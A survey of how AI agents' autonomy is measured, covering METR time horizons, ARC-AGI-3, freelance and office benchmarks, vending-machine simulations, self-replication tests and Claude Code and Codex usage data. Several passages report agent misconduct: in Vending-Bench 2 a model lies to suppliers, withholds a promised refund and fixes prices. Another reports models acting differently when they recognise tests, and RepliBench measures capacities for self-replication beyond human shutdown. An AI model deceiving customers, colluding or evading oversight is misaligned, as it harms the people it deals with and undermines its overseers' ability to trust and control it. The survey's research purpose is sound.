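*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises a developer's total training compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Rapid growth from a small start would therefore be temporary. In the November update, the doubling time was 3.6 months, so the pace had not returned to the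 old seven months per doubling.

Another way to judge how much reasoning matters is to stop the model from writing any. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* did this with a different set of tasks and estimated a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with a work week for the full agent on METR's tasks. The ratio between these figures doesn't measure what reasoning adds, because the tasks differ and Astra had nearly saturated the smaller set.

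But even 15 minutes was a surprise, because the same researchers had earlier predicted that models answering without a chain of thought could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. So models have also become much better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning. Astra did especially well on tasks that need several steps in sequence, possibly because of the looping described earlier.

AI systems may also have sped up the research that produces their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a separate METR study of Anthropic found capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026) accepts much of this in *Updates from METR report* but attributes part of the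 faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made each unit of research effort more productive.

These explanations can both be right, for different periods. Reasoning models arrived early enough to have sped up progress in 2024 and 2025, while the study of Anthropic concerns a further acceleration after that. That study used a general capability index, and the time-horizon trend doesn't clearly show the same doubling in the pace of progress. A 3.6-month doubling time lies between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. But a trend line fitted over several years would be slow to show a recent change.

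Reasoning training probably explains a large part of the faster growth in task length since 2024, but the timing alone doesn't show how much came instead from larger compute budgets, better scaffolds or changes in the tasks. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to test models on METR's tasks that are identical except for whether they received the reinforcement learning.

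### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It used the models' results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

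The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that took them a few minutes. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflected much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows both as the same tenfold gain.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether their curve was just fitting noise by dividing the tasks into five groups of related tasks. They fitted the curve to four groups, used it to predict the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The largest differences were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

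This is a serious correction for models of GPT-4's generation, but it does little to undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points almost matched METR's plot after rescaling. METR's plot can therefore show the growth in ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

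The finding matters more for future measurements, because the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI may not stay straight beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, measured horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement. If they are much harder, horizons could rise only slightly despite large improvements. A method that assumes a straight line would not detect either case. METR's November update extended the measurement into this range.

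The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. But Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship was strong overall in METR's software tasks.

### Errors in the human times

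A more basic objection is that METR often doesn't know how long its tasks take people. Contractors typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worse for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5. In the November 2026 suite, most of the human times are estimates.

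In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human task times as uncertain. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

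An error that affects all task times equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also half as long, and horizons still grow by the same factor from one model to the next. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

The known errors also bias the estimates in different directions. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times probably overstate how long experts need, since professionals usually know the code they work on.

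Errors that grow with task length are harder to dismiss, because they would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger contractors. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and progress has been faster than the plot shows. Expert estimates that are too high for long tasks would have the opposite effect, inflating recent horizons the most. The replies to this objection are therefore strong for the period up to 2025, when many tasks near the frontier had measured times, and weaker for the results of late 2026.

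### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task requires. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals its 50% horizon. Ord's model is the step-accuracy formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. It fitted METR's first data well, but its predictions for long tasks are very different from those of the logistic curve. The table compares the two for an agent with an 8-hour horizon.

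| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 6% |

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is about 2.6 hours instead of 1.6, but the agent is unlikely to finish a task several times longer than its 50% horizon. The choice of curve hardly matters for some purposes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), using mathematical programming problems, found that both kinds of curve produced similar model rankings and horizons of similar size.

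Later analyses found that agents succeed at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. In 2026 Ord concluded that the constant-rate hypothesis was probably wrong and that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. That would be encouraging for unattended work, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail in each later hour.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and the agent's failure rate is constant within every task. Its average success rate is then about 45% on 8-hour tasks and 36% on 16-hour tasks. Success falls by more than half over the first eight hours but by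 only about a fifth over the next eight. The failure rate appears to fall only because, after eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks.

According to Zhao, this ambiguity arises when a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The curve is then compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The example with a slope of 0.6 meets this condition, because its 80% horizon of 1.6 hours is a fifth of its 50% horizon of 8 hours.

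If the mixture of tasks is responsible, an agent run repeatedly on the same tasks should tend to succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. This happens often in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if only the task's length mattered.

Zhao shows how to use these repeated results to estimate the failure rate within a task. Merlet Echavarría had found that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter if an agent must succeed in all four runs. In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. The smaller reduction suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

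That result assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour, which METR's data can't test. Zhao tested this assumption on artificial tasks with two openly available reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the extra material in the longer prompt. Ord's original model is therefore best treated as a convenient approximation, and it is still unclear whether the failure rate rises or falls over the course of a real task.

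Whether an agent's failure rate falls or rises during a task would affect how people supervise it. If most failures come early, a developer could check the agent's plan and first results and then leave it alone. If the rate rises, the later stages need more attention.

### Clean tasks and judgment tasks

Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people, rather than an automatic score, judged the work as a whole. For example, an agent's patch to the billing program might pass every test but copy the same calculation into six files, and an experienced developer would send it back.

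METR accepts this criticism. It warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. It defends the measure by noting that the horizon has grown exponentially in other fields too, though its length differs between them. This supports the claim that AI is improving quickly in general, but most of those comparisons also need tasks with a definite score.

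METR's November 2026 update also included judgment tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

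The models had improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar." Evidently a design can come close to METR's standard and still be one that its researchers would not use. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

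These results fit the experiments in which training on checkable tasks carried over only partly to conversation, but they are too few to show whether the gap is closing. A grade such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted to hours, and there is no series of past grades long enough to fit a trend. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore shouldn't be applied to choosing a research direction, or even to ordinary work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates far shorter horizons for that ordinary work.

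## Tests with simulated jobs and unfamiliar environments

METR's tasks come with clear written instructions. Other researchers build a setting, such as an unexplained game or a small shop, and leave an agent to work in it. The agent has to find out what to do in the game, or keep the shop going for months of simulated time. Both are closer to unsupervised work than a well-specified task is.

### Games with no instructions

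In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a set of turn-based games that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

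The score depends on how many actions the agent takes to finish a level, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

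When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize dropped games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below that for both models. Scores then rose rapidly. The table gives results on hidden games. Most of these results are from ARC Prize, and the newest figures for the standard setup are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

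| Model | Tested (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. ARC Prize lists the model's 97.7% score without naming the setup, which was presumably the adapted one. By either figure, Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

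### Crediting the model or the scaffold

The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly at first. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, as ChatGPT and Codex do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

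According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardized setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. By September, the organization was publishing scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

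The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cited the gap in Astra's scores as a reason to credit the scaffold. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup and its reasoning effort set to "none," compared with 62.7% with the standard setup at maximum effort. Remembering earlier work improved its score more than extra reasoning about each move did.

But the headline goes too far. The best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to about 80% in eight months, and the adapted setup can't explain any of that gain. The same two memory features also helped Sol much less. It reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Memory helps a model that can form a good theory of the game, and such a model can't build on its theory if the scaffold discards it. The gains from the model and from memory therefore can't be counted as separate shares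 of the score.

Scaffolds built specially for these games contain their designers' ideas about how to play. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build some around three of the games, then tried them on others. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models without changing the models' weights. However, anyone can study the public games they used, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. To show how little a score on the public games proves, ARC Prize released a scaffold that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

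The foundation's 2026 competition gives better evidence that good engineering can make up for a weaker model, because entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics processor. The agents tested ideas about a game in short bursts and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder credits the combination of many such choices rather than any single component. For comparison, the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 5.8% in ARC Prize's own October test.

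Some of the early failures may have had little to do with reasoning about rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games, cleared every level of the text versions. ARC Prize had concluded that perception was not the limiting factor, because a model with the right scaffold could complete a game in its original format. The rewritten games are only approximate copies, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement, but it suggests that the first scores understated how well models could discover rules.

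*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark leaves memory, tools, planning and the number of model calls to whoever builds the scaffold. The adapted score is more useful to a company that will run an agent through its developer's own product, because it reflects the settings the company will use. The standard score is better for comparing models.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the test covers a narrow kind of work, games with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize doesn't treat beating them as proof of general capability. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

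### Freelance projects and office deliverables

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 used work that people had been paid to do, and they seemed to contradict each other. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete projects from freelancers. The projects included animations, architectural plans, product designs, video games and data analysis, and half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver everything the client had ordered. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, made by Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%.

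*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a financial spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5 in 38.8%.

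GPT-5 therefore matched a professional on more than a third of the tasks in GDPval but on fewer than one in fifty of the freelance projects. Both tests compared the model's work with a human's and counted ties in the model's favor, so the standard of judgment explains little of the gap. The work itself was very different. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models handle well. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agent's tools for inspecting these worked poorly for it. Some of the agents' submissions had missing parts or files that would not open.

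A whole project also fails if one necessary part fails. If a project needs four deliverables and an agent matches a professional on each one 39% of the time, independently, it will match on all four only about 2% of the time. The same ability can therefore produce two very different percentages, though this explains at most part of the difference, since many freelance projects have a single main deliverable.

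In GDPval, the model also gets help from an expert, who has already decided what needs doing, written the request and gathered the files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do better with more context. In ordinary office work, working out what needs doing can be much of the job. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this either, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client.

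Scores on GDPval have since risen steeply. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, and the following March it reported 83% for GPT-5.4. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% …* (2026) noted that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The first results of the Remote Labor Index are more than a year old, so they may not apply to the models of late 2026.

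A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 lost, they rated most of its work as usable but about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning they could cause real harm, such as by giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. A person who checks every deliverable may catch these failures, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone needs to know how common they are.

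### Running a shop for months

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether an agent stays coherent over a great many easy steps. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is its net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock. One run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the agent can read at once, so it has to keep notes.

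Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model collapsed in some runs. Typically the agent believed an order had already arrived, failed to find the goods, and made more and more mistakes instead of checking. In one run, an agent decided the business had closed, saw the daily fee continue and tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. The collapses did not happen mainly when the agent's memory filled up, so a larger context window alone would probably not have prevented them.

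According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with one vending machine. Gemini 3 Pro ended the simulated year with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Agents had become steadier, but they were still far from the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could make.

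Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested the job in the real world. In Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on the office's messaging system, while Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave so many discounts that its margins disappeared. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced it would end the discount but was offering it again within days.

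In the simulation, a formula determines how many drinks customers buy at each price, so no simulated customer pleads for a discount or invents a policy that entitles them to one. The real customers did this constantly, partly for fun, and a model trained to be helpful was inclined to agree.

The second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and most weeks no longer ended in a loss. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a lot. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the agents into giving away nearly everything, and the shop ended more than $1,000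 in debt.

Results improved between the two phases, but people stocked the shelves, fixed the tools and redesigned the procedures after each failure. Project Vend therefore measures how well the agents did with engineers overseeing the business, even though the agents made most of the daily decisions.

### Twelve hours with a hidden judge

Agents running a simulated shop rarely learn why a month went badly. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, measures how much agents improve when they do get feedback. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks took human experts 57 hours on average and up to 320 hours. Each agent works for at least 12 hours.

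The agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate system, which checks the work against hidden test cases or private grading criteria and returns a score or comments. For example, an agent writing a financial report might get several rounds of criticism, as a consultant might from a client. The testers also periodically score the unfinished work without telling the agent.

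ByteDance's researchers gave five models three 12-hour attempts at each task. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time:

score after time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^β)

Here m is the time the model takes to reach half of its ceiling, and β is how sharply it improves around that point. Suppose a model has a ceiling of 60 points, m is 3 hours and β is 1. It will have 30 points after 3 hours and 48 after 12. Another 12 hours will add only about 5 more.

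The curve fits very closely, and one fitted to only the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the run well. But it describes an average. On single tasks, agents got stuck for hours, made sudden breakthroughs or went backwards, so a developer with one job to finish can't count on smooth progress. The curve also can't show a decline, because it tracks the best score so far. Other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, so the data support steady improvement with diminishing returns more strongly than they support this particular formula.

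In EdgeBench, agents that kept working from their earlier experience did better than agents that restarted from scratch with the same total time. This is good evidence that long runs do more than allow extra attempts. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months, close to the 3.6-month doubling time METR found for time horizons. The two figures measure different things, because an EdgeBench agent earns partial credit and may never finish the 57-hour job.

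The hidden judge makes the results less informative about unsupervised work. No person intervenes, but the judge software gives the agent feedback on the quality of its work, which a person would often have to do otherwise. A company without such a judge would have to provide the feedback itself or accept less improvement.

### Whether agents could sustain themselves

Some safety researchers test a more extreme form of independence: whether an agent could keep itself running without human help. They worry that people might be unable to shut down a system that could pay for its own computing power and make working copies of itself. METR ran an early version of this test in 2023 with four agents and 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

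The UK government's AI Security Institute published a larger suite called RepliBench in April 2025. It breaks self-replication into parts, including acquiring resources, obtaining a copy of a model and keeping it running, and tests each in a controlled environment. When given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

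Success on the parts doesn't mean that an agent could complete the whole task, which would require getting through every stage in a single run. The tests also replace some real services with simplified stand-ins and allow ten attempts, while a single failure in the real world might alert somebody. Still, scores this high on the parts are less reassuring than the scores of 2023, and models have improved greatly since these results. The tests measure only capability, because they instruct the agent to try and so can't show how likely it is to try unprompted.

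### Agents that recognize a test

A model that has seen a test's format in training may do well for reasons that won't carry over to other work. When ARC Prize checked Gemini 3 on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colors exactly as those puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the colors. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on similar data. It made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games unlike the public ones for this reason.

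Models can also detect signs that a situation is artificial without having seen the test before. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Transcripts of agents were among the easiest for models to classify, probably because a simulated company tends to be tidier than a real one and its emails arrive just when the task needs them.

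This can bias a result in either direction. A model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often in certain tests when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test. But a model that treats a situation as unreal may also do things it would otherwise avoid. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never sent it, lied to suppliers and, in the Arena, coordinated prices with its competitors. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it sometimes referred to "in-game" time.

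Andon Labs can't tell from the simulation alone whether the same model would cheat real customers. To find out, someone would have to give the model a real shop and check how it handles refunds. The $8,000 is also harder to interpret as a measure of business skill, because some of it came from conduct that could get a real shop sued.

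## Usage records: how much independence people give agents

Test suites measure what agents can do alone, but researchers need records of ordinary use to find out how much people let them do alone. AI companies hold most of these records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two kinds. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, Anthropic can follow whole sessions from the first request to the last. The public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, covers a wider range of work, but only as separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these calls and could not reliably tell which ones belonged to the same job.

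### How long agents work before stopping

Anthropic's main measure is the length of a turn, which starts when Claude Code begins work on a prompt and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed near 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

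Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and so does a lead agent whose subagents work in parallel. More ambitious requests make turns longer, while many cautious new users can make them shorter. If an agent repairs the billing program entirely on its own in 40 seconds, the log records only a short turn.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Still, as in Anthropic's data, most turns were very short and a few were long.

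Both sets of turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. They leave out agents that run on a schedule or inside other software, and those agents may be the most independent.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

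Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from operator toward approver on the scale of user roles.

This is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from their first session, and they may interrupt more because they give it harder work.

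Approval prompts may also involve less supervision than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless. To test how closely people check prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers.

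Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions this way, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

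In a survey of developers, those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This complicates but doesn't refute Anthropic's account of experienced users. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the kind of supervision Anthropic describes.

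Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has set another default. An automated classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published these results to support its own product decision, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large.

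The change also makes it harder to compare later records with earlier ones. Before August, a user's choice to turn off approvals was some evidence that they trusted the agent. Now many people will run agents without approving each action only because they never changed the default.

### Questions and corrections

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

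By contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (in about 4.5% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). The difference may come from the users, who were all working on public projects, or from how questions were counted. The study appears to count a question only when the agent uses a special tool for asking, which would miss questions at the end of ordinary replies. The claim that agents ask more often than people interrupt therefore needs confirmation from other data.

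Interruptions are also a small part of the correction people do, most of which comes after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that about 46% of users' prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The figure is approximate because a language model labeled the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts. Even a much lower figure would mean that an agent can work through a whole turn without interruption and still depend heavily on a person between turns.

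### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured autonomy by counting decisions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

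In the billing example, the developer would decide that invoices dated 31 January are due on the last day of February, and the agent would decide how to calculate that date. The agent has a lot of freedom over the method and much less over the goal, a difference that turn length can't measure.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. The model rated users' expertise on a five-point scale. A prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one, a difference of 140%. But experts also do different work, so Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model used. After that adjustment, each step up the scale added about 9% more actions, which compounds to roughly 40% from novice to expert.

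Sessions rated intermediate or higher were also more likely to end in verified success, such as passing tests or committed code (28% to 33%, compared with 15% for novices). However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

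### Longer requests and parallel agents in Codex

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of them at OpenAI, found in OpenAI's records that the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total at more than 5 million. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex through organizations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though such a large multiple implies that the starting number was small. Still, among people with individual accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, fewer than 1% had used Codex.

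More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Running several at once was far more common inside OpenAI, where 28.6% of users ran five or more. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once. Running several agents at once limits how closely a person can watch each one, so it is a better sign of delegation than a long turn.

OpenAI's median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, roughly equal to three agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools well, so their use is not typical, but it may indicate where use is heading.

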